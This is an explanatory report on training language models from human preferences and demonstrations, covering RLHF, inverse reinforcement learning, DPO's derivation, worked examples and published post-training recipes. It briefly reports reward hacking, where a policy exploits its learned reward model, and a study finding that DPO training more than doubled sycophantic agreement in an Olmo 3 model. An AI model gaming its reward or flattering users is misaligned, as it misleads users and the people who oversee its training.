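# Learning from preferences and demonstrations without an explicit reward function

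## Why skip the reward function, and what skipping it can mean

Learning from preferences and demonstrations is a branch of machine learning in which people show a system what they want, or choose between its attempts, instead of writing it as a formula. Much of it belongs to reinforcement learning, where an agent (a program acting in an environment) tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. A *reward function* assigns a number to each outcome, or to each action in a situation, with higher numbers meaning better. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a response.

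In chess the reward is easy to write down: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. For most tasks it is harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function often leads to behaviour that scores well without doing what people want.

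Designers therefore turn to data about people. A *demonstration* is a record of someone doing the task. A *preference pair* is two attempts at the task, plus a person's judgement of which is better. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with a student who asks a language model how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration is a good answer, which advises the student to apologise, explain and promise a new date. The preference pair contains that answer and a worse one, which advises the student to say they were busy and leave the professor to deal with it. It also records that the annotator chose the polite answer.

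The simplest way to use demonstrations is to copy them, by training the policy to give them high probability, without any reward. Roboticists call this behavioural cloning; for language models it is usually called supervised fine-tuning. Copying fails when people can recognise good behaviour but can't produce it, as with a robot that has many joints and a body unlike a human's. Skalse goes further in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, arguing that reward maximisation, or something very like it, is the only way to specify goals without being limited by what people already know how to do. A chess program trained on human games might end up slightly better than the players it copies, but it needs something to maximise if it is to outclass them. This is a serious argument for rewards, and any assessment of the methods in this report has to consider it.

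### The two-stage method

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward function to preference pairs and then optimises a policy against it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it at OpenAI to build InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They first hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts. The resulting model served as the *reference policy*, the starting point that later training should stay close to.

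In the first stage the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 preference pairs. On these pairs the team trained an explicit reward model, a language model whose output is a single number. The link between that number and the contractors' choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

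Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. A response's chance of winning depends only on the difference in reward. Two responses with equal reward each win half the time, while a response that leads by 1 wins 73% of the time and one that leads by 2 wins 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). The loss for a pair is about 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2 and about 2.13 if it trails by 2.

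The formula can be derived from an assumption about human error. Suppose that a person perceives each response's reward plus a random disturbance, and picks whichever response looks better. If the disturbances are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry model. Many authors also multiply the rewards by a factor, written κ here, that sets how closely choices follow the rewards. At κ = 0 the person chooses at random, and at very large κ the person always picks the better option. For any κ above 0, mistakes should be very rare when the gap in reward is large enough. Christiano and colleagues thought their own raters might make mistakes however obvious the answer, so they built in a 10% chance that any given answer was random.

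The second stage optimises the policy π. It searches for the π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, equal to β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy, averaged over the new policy's responses. For example, if the reference policy chooses between two responses with probability 0.5 each, and the trained policy chooses them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the favoured response has reward 1 and the other 0, the shift raises the average reward by 0.4. The penalty is 0.04 at β = 0.1, so the shift raises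 the objective, but at β = 2 the penalty is 0.74 and the shift lowers it.

The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Ouyang and colleagues maximised their version of the objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update small. Their labellers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), commercial developers usually repeat the two stages, revising the preference data and the reward model as they go, so RLHF is closer to a continuing process than to a single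 algorithm.

### Rewards from demonstrations

Demonstrations can also serve as evidence about a reward. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem of recovering a reward function from behaviour that is assumed to be optimal. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which derives a policy from a reward. A typical algorithm starts with a candidate reward, computes how someone would act under it, compares that with the demonstrations and adjusts the reward. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) narrowed the search by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which for a driver might include speed and distance from other cars. A recovered reward is useful because it can guide behaviour in situations that nobody demonstrated. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and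 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application, in which a team fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

Nobody observes a reward, though. Skalse points out that every method of this kind, including RLHF, therefore rests on an assumption about how the reward produces the data. RLHF usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model, while inverse reinforcement learning assumes a model of how well the demonstrator acts.

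### Reasons to avoid a single fitted reward

The alternatives became popular mainly for a practical reason. RLHF with PPO uses four models: the policy, the reward model, the reference policy and a value model, which estimates the expected reward for a response. *OPPO* (2025) describes a training step in which the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, the reference policy is used to calculate the penalty, and the value model provides the baseline for judging whether each response did better than expected. A run repeats this step hundreds of times.

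Reinforcement learning with a learned reward model also requires a lot of tuning. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) counts 12 or more interacting settings beyond those of ordinary fine-tuning, compared with two to four for methods such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Ouyang and colleagues found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, and used a 6-billion-parameter one throughout. The policy can also exploit the trained reward model. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) lists this vulnerability, called reward hacking, among the approach's weaknesses, along with instability and high memory use.

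The practical complaint has lost some of its force. A newer algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), drops the value model and compares each response with others to the same prompt. Where a simple rule can check the answer, as in mathematics, the reward model is unnecessary too, and *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) counts only two remaining models. But no such rule exists for most of what people want from a language model. In any case, the resources needed to fit a reward are not evidence that a reward is the wrong thing to fit.

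A more basic difficulty is that the data rarely determine a single reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call a reward function *partially identifiable* when several reward functions fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. For the student's question, suppose reward A gives 2 to the polite answer and 0 to the blunt one, while reward B gives them 7 and 5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, both rewards predict that annotators choose the polite answer 88% of the time, so more comparisons can't distinguish them. Adding any constant to the rewards of all responses to a given prompt likewise leaves the predictions unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues handled this by convention, shifting their rewards so that the contractors' demonstrations scored zero on average.

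In that case the arbitrariness does no harm, because Rafailov and colleagues show that rewards differing only by such a shift lead to the same policy under the penalised objective. Demonstrations can leave a more troublesome ambiguity. For example, a walker might always take the left path at a certain fork, and that path leads to a café. One reward gives 1 for reaching the café, and another gives 1 for taking the left path, wherever it goes. Both explain the walks perfectly. If the café moves to the right-hand path, the two rewards favour opposite turns, and we can't tell from the old walks which reward to trust. Rawat and Rust make the general point that, in sequential decisions, rewards that predict the same behaviour in one environment can predict different behaviour once actions have different consequences.

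A very large set of reward functions can explain the same demonstrations. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Such a reward therefore explains every demonstration. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and proposed heuristics for it, such as choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) stress that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. A heuristic can select a single reward, but part of that result comes from the heuristic and is not evidence about the demonstrator.

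There may be no reward function to find, although both of these complaints assume there is one. Christiano and colleagues say that a reward function generates a person's preferences if the person prefers one stretch of behaviour to another whenever the first has the higher total reward. Such preferences cannot form a cycle, but a group's majority preferences can, even when each member is consistent. A reward function also makes any two options comparable, because either one total is higher or the two are equal. Christiano and colleagues let their raters answer that they could not compare two clips, but left those answers out of the training data because the method could not use them.

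It is hard to tell from the usual statistics how much this matters in practice. The labellers who trained InstructGPT agreed about 73% of the time. One shared reward plus random error could produce that figure, and so could a group of people who want different things. Ouyang and colleagues have some evidence for the first explanation. When they trained reward models on four-fifths of their labellers and tested them on the rest, accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%, so most of what the models had learned carried over from one person to another. But the company had screened and instructed these contractors, and average accuracy can look good even when preferences among particular sets of responses form a cycle. The Bradley-Terry fit gives every response a score whether or not a single reward explains the preferences.

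### Three meanings of "without an explicit reward function"

Authors use "without an explicit reward function" for methods that have little in common. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), an earlier survey, sorts work that uses preferences by what the system learns from them: a policy directly, a model of the preferences, or a reward function. To judge guarantees, it is more useful to ask what the designer assumes about the reward, because a method that trains only a policy may still depend on a reward.

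**The reward is implicit.** In DPO, Rafailov and colleagues train the policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning loop. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, groups DPO and its descendants as "direct alignment algorithms". Rafailov and colleagues still assume that a hidden reward generates the preferences, through the Bradley-Terry model or a close relative, and the trained policy gives an estimate of that reward. The estimate is β times the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the reference policy. With β = 0.1, a response that training has made ten times as likely has an implicit reward of 0.23, and one made half as likely has −0.07. From that gap, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people prefer the first response 57% of the time.

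A reward read off a policy is a numerical claim about people, and it can be wrong in the same ways as the output of a reward model. Rawat and Rust point out that the logarithm of a demonstrator's action probabilities, treated as the reward, fits the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly but in general differs from the true reward. In control tasks such as robotics, a value function, which estimates the total future reward that follows from an action, can play the part that the policy plays in DPO. Implicit-reward methods avoid the work of training a separate reward model, but they still assume that a reward exists.

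**The designer keeps many rewards.** The standard example is Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assigns a probability to every candidate reward and updates those probabilities with each demonstration. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a general form of the update that also covers comparisons. For example, say there are two equally likely candidates. One rewards politeness and scores the polite answer 2 points above the blunt one, while the other rewards brevity and scores the blunt answer 1 point higher. With κ = 1, an annotator picks the polite answer 88% of the time under the first candidate and 27% under the second. One such choice raises the probability of the politeness reward from 50% to 77%, and a second raises it to 91%.

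If the designer assumes instead that people never err (the limit of very large κ), a single choice of the polite answer rules out the brevity reward. The reward functions that remain consistent with the data and the assumptions form a *feasible reward set*. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) defines such sets for an optimal demonstrator and for two kinds of approximately optimal demonstrator. Keeping the whole set avoids an arbitrary choice among rewards that fit equally well, but it still assumes that the true reward is one of the candidates, and the computation is often intractable. Jeon and colleagues observe that researchers then use approximations, or the single most likely reward, which brings back the explicit reward function.

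**The designer assumes no reward.** Nash learning from human feedback, for example, fits a model that takes two responses and predicts how often people prefer one to the other, without scoring either response separately. It then looks for a *Nash policy*, one that no other policy beats more than half the time. The method can handle circular preferences because the predicted percentages don't have to match any ranking. But unlike DPO, it requires training a second model, and Zeng and colleagues warn that finding a Nash policy is harder than the optimisation in RLHF because the policy has to hold up against an opponent that is learning at the same time. Plain copying of demonstrations also assumes no reward and takes far less computation, but the demonstrator's behaviour has to be good enough to copy.

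## Direct Preference Optimization: a policy that doubles as a reward estimate

For any given reward function, a short formula gives the exact policy that maximises RLHF's penalised objective. DPO inverts this formula, so that it starts with a policy and gives the reward function for which that policy is best. Rafailov and colleagues saw that this turns a loss for fitting rewards into a loss for fitting policies.

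### From the penalised objective to the loss

Take a single prompt x and hold the reward r fixed. RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). The solution multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) is the normalising term, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

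r(x, y) = β log [π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

To see that π_r really is the optimum, substitute this expression for r into the objective. The reference policy drops out and leaves

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r)

Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best choice is π = π_r. This assumes that π can be any distribution over responses, but a neural network of limited size may not be able to represent π_r exactly.

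This solution predates language models. Zeng and colleagues find it in the discrete choice literature, where it describes the behaviour of a person who weighs reward against a penalty for departing from a default. One interpretation is that the penalty reflects the person's limited capacity to process information.

The formula does not directly give a training method, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Llama 3, Meta's 2024 language model, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are roughly 10²⁵⁵ possible responses of 50 tokens. RLHF avoids the sum by sampling responses and improving the policy step by step with PPO.

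DPO avoids it by cancellation. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and β log Z(x) appears in both rewards. Subtracting one from the other removes it:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( β log [π_r(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log [π_r(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] )

This expresses the probability of a human choice in terms of two policies, without a reward function. Rafailov and colleagues then put the policy in training, π_θ, in the place of π_r and fit it by maximum likelihood. The DPO loss is the average, over the preference pairs, of

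−log σ( β log [π_θ(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x)] − β log [π_θ(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)] )

The DPO loss is the loss used to train an RLHF reward model, except that an implicit reward replaces the reward model's output. The implicit reward is β times the log of the ratio between the response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so computing the loss takes one pass of each response through the policy and one through the reference policy, with no sampling during training.

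Z(x) also cancels for rankings of more than two responses. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to these rankings by treating each one as a series of choices, first of the best response overall, then of the best one remaining, and so on. Z(x) cancels in each choice because all the responses answer the same prompt.

Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the step is proportional to β · σ(r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen)), where r̂ is the implicit reward. At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so every implicit reward is 0 and the σ factor is 0.5. The factor rises to 0.88 if the rejected response's implicit reward is 2 points higher than the chosen one's, and falls to 0.12 if it is 2 points lower. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the policy still ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues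 found that raising one probability and lowering the other without this factor could make the model degenerate.

Ideally, the reference policy itself generates the responses in the pairs. In public preference datasets, the responses often come from another model that is unavailable. Rafailov and colleagues therefore first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use it as the reference policy, which reduces the mismatch between the reference policy and the model that generated the data.

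### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and β = 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.36 | 0.36 | −0.33 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 2.22 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.33 |

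The fourth column adds up to Z = 3.78, and dividing each entry by Z gives the optimal probabilities. The optimal policy has an average reward of 1.534 and a penalty of 0.205, for a net score of 1.329. Keeping the reference policy would score 1.1. Always answering B would give a reward of 2 but a penalty of 1.20, for a net score of 0.80.

The last column is the implicit reward. Each entry is 1.33 below the true reward because log Z = 1.33, but B is still 1 above A, and A is still 1 above C. Because these differences are unchanged, the Bradley-Terry model makes the same predictions from the implicit rewards as from the true ones.

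In the table, A's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.36 even though people usually prefer A to C. A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z, here 1.33, so a negative implicit reward doesn't mean that a response is bad. The policy's probabilities alone don't rank the responses by reward either. At β = 5, the optimal probabilities of A, B and C are 0.49, 0.36 and 0.16, so the policy still gives A more often than B, although B has the higher reward. Dividing each probability by its reference probability ranks B above A.

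DPO has to estimate this from choices alone. Suppose many annotators compare responses A and B, and 73% choose B, as predicted when B's reward is 1 higher than A's. The average loss is 0.69 if the two implicit rewards are equal, 0.58 if B's is higher by 1, and 0.66 if B's is higher by 2. The loss rises again because a larger gap increases the loss on the comparisons where annotators chose A. If everybody had chosen B, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened, and no finite gap would minimise it.

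### Why a constant for each prompt does not matter

Since rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt are interchangeable here, Rafailov and colleagues treat them as one equivalence class. They prove that every class contains exactly one member of the form β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. The proof assumes that β is positive and that the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class produces that member. In the example, adding 5 to all three rewards multiplies Z by e⁵ and leaves the last column of the table unchanged.

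So DPO's form of reward can produce any pattern of choices that a Bradley-Terry reward could, as long as the policy can be any distribution. It also settles the arbitrary constant in the reward without a separate convention. Zeng and colleagues mention another way to settle it, by fixing the reward of one reference action in advance.

For ranking, the constant is irrelevant. Predicting which of two responses an annotator will choose, or picking the best of ten samples, always involves responses to one prompt. Comparisons across prompts are another matter. If a summary of one article has an implicit reward of 0.67 and a summary of a second article has 0.3, it does not follow that the first summary is better, since each number has had a different β log Z(x) subtracted from it. A developer who wants to know which prompts a model handles badly can't read the answer off the implicit reward. (An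 ordinary reward model trained only on comparisons within prompts has the same limitation.)

Leaving out the normalising constant does not change the optimum, but Rafailov and colleagues show that it can make PPO's estimated gradient very noisy and training unstable. DPO needs no baseline to correct for this. PPO users either learn a value function, which can itself be hard to train, or subtract the reward of a human-written response, which amounts to estimating the constant from a single sample.

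All this concerns the reward that an exactly optimal policy would encode. Experiments are needed to determine how well a trained policy's implicit reward scores new responses.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in 2023 on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

In the most controlled test, GPT-2-large was trained to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward and also labelled the preference pairs, so the researchers could measure exactly how much reward each method gained for a given divergence from the reference policy. Over 22 training runs with different settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence. It beat even a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly. That version didn't have to estimate the reward, so its shortfall must have come from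 the optimisation.

In the second task, models summarised posts from the forum site Reddit. The team compared their output with human-written summaries, using GPT-4 as the judge. All the fine-tuned models started from the same version of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. DPO won about 61% of its comparisons and PPO 57%, both at sampling temperature 0, where the model always takes the most likely next token. At higher temperatures, PPO's performance could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's declined much less. Fine-tuning on the chosen summaries alone brought little improvement. DPO's best win rate also exceeded that of "best of N", which samples N responses and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. In a direct comparison, human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time.

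For dialogue, the team used Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Among the methods that needed little compute, only DPO produced answers that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's own chosen responses. It did about as well as best of 128, or better. The team could not find a prompt or temperature at which a publicly available PPO model beat the untuned Pythia, so they used best of 128 as a rough stand-in for PPO.

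They also tested the Reddit summarisers on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. At temperature 0, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's did so 26% of the time. This is some evidence that DPO's advantage extends beyond the kind of text it was trained on, though it comes from a single pair of models.

The win rates also depend on the judge. When asked only to pick the better summary, GPT-4 preferred DPO to PPO 47% of the time. When the prompt also mentioned conciseness, it preferred DPO 54% of the time, closer to the human raters' 58%, and the team used that prompt for its main results. GPT-4 agreed with individual human raters in this comparison about as often as the raters agreed with each other, roughly two-thirds of the time. DPO's four-point lead over PPO on the summarisation task is therefore smaller than the seven-point change from rewording the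 judge's prompt. The experiments showed that DPO, a much simpler method, could match RLHF at this scale, but they are weaker evidence that it was better, particularly since the dialogue task lacked a working PPO baseline.

### Where developers use DPO now

DPO spread quickly, often alongside the reward models it was supposed to replace. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a 2026 podcast episode, Nathan Lambert and Timbers review published recipes for post-training, the stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. Both had worked on such recipes at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Meta's recipe for Llama 3 ran for six rounds and used no online reinforcement learning. In each round, a reward model selected the best of several sampled responses, and the developers fine-tuned on the selected responses and then applied DPO. Ai2's Tülu 3,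 from November 2024, used a simpler sequence of supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the answer is right.

Ai2 kept that sequence for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives scores after each stage. These are some of the results for the 32-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before answering, in its original release:

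| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| Chat quality (AlpacaEval 2) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 |

On the first three tests, DPO contributed more than the reinforcement learning that followed it. DPO lowered the score for following precise instructions by 3.3 points, well beyond the variation between repeated runs (a standard deviation of about 0.9 points), but reinforcement learning more than made up the loss. The Olmo team also found that reinforcement learning brought larger gains after DPO than straight after supervised fine-tuning.

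Much of the preference data in such a recipe does not record anyone's preferences. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down the data in Olmo 3's DPO stage into 125,000 "delta learning" pairs, 125,000 pairs in which GPT-4.1 picked the winner and the loser from the output of 23 open models, and 10,000 pairs of longer conversations. Timbers explains that developers make delta learning pairs by taking responses from a larger and a smaller model of the same family and labelling the larger model's response as preferred.

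The DPO loss works the same way on such pairs, but the implicit reward has a different meaning. In the derivation, it estimates whatever produced the choices. For these pairs, that is largely the difference between strong and weak models, so any behavior more common in larger models can increase the implicit reward, whether or not people like it. The 2026 analysis found a possible example in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose rate of sycophantic agreement (roughly, going along with whatever the user thinks) more than doubled in the DPO stage and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on the delta learning pairs alone produced more sycophantic agreement than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone.

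Outside Ai2, DPO has become less common in the leading published recipes. Timbers dates the change to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025 whose developers made large-scale reinforcement learning the main stage of training. Other developers followed, and those that still use preference data usually incorporate it through the reward in reinforcement learning. In several 2026 recipes, developers train specialist models for mathematics, coding and other subjects, then train a single model to match the specialists on its own responses.

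Lambert's explanation is that DPO mostly corrects small flaws left by fine-tuning on other models' output, and that developers with a more refined process have fewer of these flaws. Olmo 3 fits this account because its reasoning examples came largely from other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Timbers suspects that fashion has also played a part, because few developers have published careful tests of removing DPO. Lambert still expects DPO to be worthwhile for teams building a recipe from scratch with limited computing power.

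### When RLHF and DPO reach the same policy

DPO is derived from RLHF's own objective, and Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that both methods arrive at the same policy under idealised conditions. This makes the success of two-stage RLHF somewhat puzzling. The reward model learns about people only from the preference pairs, so it can lose information the pairs contain but can't add any, and sampling from the policy provides no new information about people either.

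The theorems compare Π, the set of policies that the policy network can represent, with R, the set of reward functions that the reward model can represent. Any policy defines a reward function, which is the log-probability it gives to each response. The central condition is that R consists of exactly the reward functions that the policies in Π define this way.

The first theorem leaves out the reference policy and replaces the penalty with an entropy bonus, the average of −log π(y|x), which favours policies that spread their probability over many responses. RLHF then fits a reward r̂ from R and looks for the policy that maximizes the sum of reward and entropy. The direct method fits a policy π̂ by using log π̂ as the reward in the Bradley-Terry model. According to the theorem, both methods give π̂.

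In the proof, both methods begin by minimising the same loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same function, r̂(x, y) = log π̂(y|x). The reinforcement learning stage then searches Π for the policy closest, in KL divergence, to the distribution proportional to exp(r̂). That distribution is π̂ itself, because exp(log π̂) = π̂, which is already a probability distribution. Since π̂ belongs to Π, reinforcement learning recovers the policy the reward model had encoded, with a divergence of zero.

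The second theorem restores the reference policy, so it covers DPO itself. Its proof uses the policy that minimises the DPO loss among all possible policies and the policy that minimises the same loss without the reference policy. The DPO loss depends on the policy only through its ratio to π_ref, so multiplying the second policy by π_ref and rescaling gives the first. In the three-response example, the policy fitted without a reference is 0.24, 0.67, 0.09. Multiplying by 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and rescaling gives the optimum of 0.36, 0.59, 0.05. The fitted reward r̂ therefore equals the logarithm of the DPO policy's ratio to π_ref, apart from a constant for each prompt. The RLHF optimum is then proportional to π_ref · exp(r̂), which is the DPO policy again.

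The result for DPO depends on all of the following:

- RLHF and DPO use the same preference pairs, the same Bradley-Terry loss and the same reference policy.
- R contains exactly the reward functions that the policies in Π define.
- Optimisation is exact in both stages of RLHF and in DPO.
- Π contains both of the policies used in the proof. This is a realizability assumption, and the version without a reference policy does not need it.
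- β is 1. Swamy and colleagues choose this value for simplicity, and the argument carries over to other values if the reward functions are rescaled to match.
- The losses have minimisers, and these are unique. Without uniqueness, the same argument shows that the two methods have the same set of optimal policies.

The condition on R and Π is somewhat realistic, because developers commonly build the reward model from the same network as the policy, often from the same checkpoint, and replace only the last layer. But similar networks don't necessarily represent exactly the same set of functions.

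The listed conditions do not require people to follow the Bradley-Terry model, or the data to be plentiful or varied. The theorems guarantee that RLHF and DPO agree, but the two methods can agree on a bad policy. Agreement here means sharing the same set of optima, so with sparse data a run of each method may still end at a different policy. For example, if no pair contains a certain response, many policies may fit the data equally well while giving that response very different probabilities.

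Swamy and colleagues prove a related result for demonstrations. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) turns demonstrations into preference pairs by treating each demonstration as better than a response the model has just generated. In a version with a linear loss, the average update is the same as in supervised fine-tuning. On average, the generated responses contribute the gradient of the policy's total probability, which is zero because that total is always 1. The theorem needs no assumption about R or Π.

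The conditions for RLHF and DPO can easily fail with actual models and finite data. A policy network may be unable to represent the optimum. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) shows for simple linear models that limited data can also affect the methods differently when rewards and policies differ in complexity. Swamy and colleagues tried to stay close to their own assumptions in a summarisation experiment by giving both methods the same starting model, preference pairs and optimiser. The policy trained using a separate reward model still produced better summaries, as rated by GPT-4o, than the one trained directly on the pairs.

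## When the model cannot represent the true reward

The derivation of DPO assumes the policy can be any distribution over responses, but a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so training can't set each probability separately. The implicit rewards have the same limit because they come from those probabilities. There may then be no setting of the parameters that expresses the true reward, even with unlimited data from people who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. RLHF's policy is also limited, but the limit affects RLHF differently.

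### DPO as a projection

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO learns in this situation. Let n_ij be the share of all comparisons that are between responses i and j. Let p*_ij be the true probability that people choose i, and p_ij the probability that the Bradley-Terry model predicts from the policy's implicit rewards. With unlimited data, the average DPO loss on this pair is −p* log p − (1 − p*) log(1 − p). This equals the KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, plus a term that does not depend on the policy. Minimising the total loss therefore means minimising

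Σ n_ij · KL(p*_ij ‖ p_ij)

The rewards that a policy class can express form a surface inside the space of all reward functions. DPO projects the true reward onto this surface by choosing the point whose predicted choices are closest to people's actual choices. If the true reward is on the surface, every term in the sum can be zero and the weights n_ij make no difference. If it isn't, a better fit on one pair means a worse fit on another, and the result depends on which pairs the annotators compared most often.

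### A three-response counterexample

Gopalan and colleagues show how severe this problem can be, using an example with one prompt and three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where each response has probability one third and the expected reward is 2.00. Raising θ makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely, and no value of θ can raise both relative to response 3.

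If β = 10, the implicit rewards of responses 1, 2 and 3 are 10θ, −10θ and 0, apart from a shared constant. The true reward of response 1 is 1 higher than that of response 3, so if annotators compare only these two responses, DPO fits the data perfectly by setting 10θ = 1, or θ = 0.1. This also gives response 2, the best one, the lowest implicit reward. The predicted probability that people choose response 1 over response 2 is then 88%, but the true probability is 27%.

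The table compares this with other sets of comparisons. The last row is for a policy that directly maximises the true reward minus the KL penalty.

| Pairs compared | θ | Probabilities of responses 1, 2, 3 | Expected reward | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.37, 0.30, 0.33 | 1.97 | 1.94 |
| Only 2 and 3 | −0.20 | 0.27, 0.40, 0.33 | 2.07 | 1.94 |
| Only 1 and 2 | −0.05 | 0.32, 0.35, 0.33 | 2.02 | 2.01 |
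| All three pairs equally | −0.04 | 0.32, 0.35, 0.33 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| None (true reward optimised) | −0.05 | 0.32, 0.35, 0.33 | 2.02 | 2.01 |

In the second row, DPO moves in the right direction but goes too far, and the penalty outweighs the gain in reward.

The first row is not quite a fair comparison with RLHF, because a reward model trained without comparisons involving response 2 could not learn its reward either. But the proof requires only that comparisons of 1 and 3 greatly outnumber the rest. If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO starts to move in the wrong direction once annotators compare 1 and 3 about 3.6 times as often as either of them. Given enough of this data, a reward model that can score each response separately would still learn the true reward. RLHF could not then lower expected reward, because the starting policy has no penalty and any policy that improves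 on its penalized objective must have at least as much reward.

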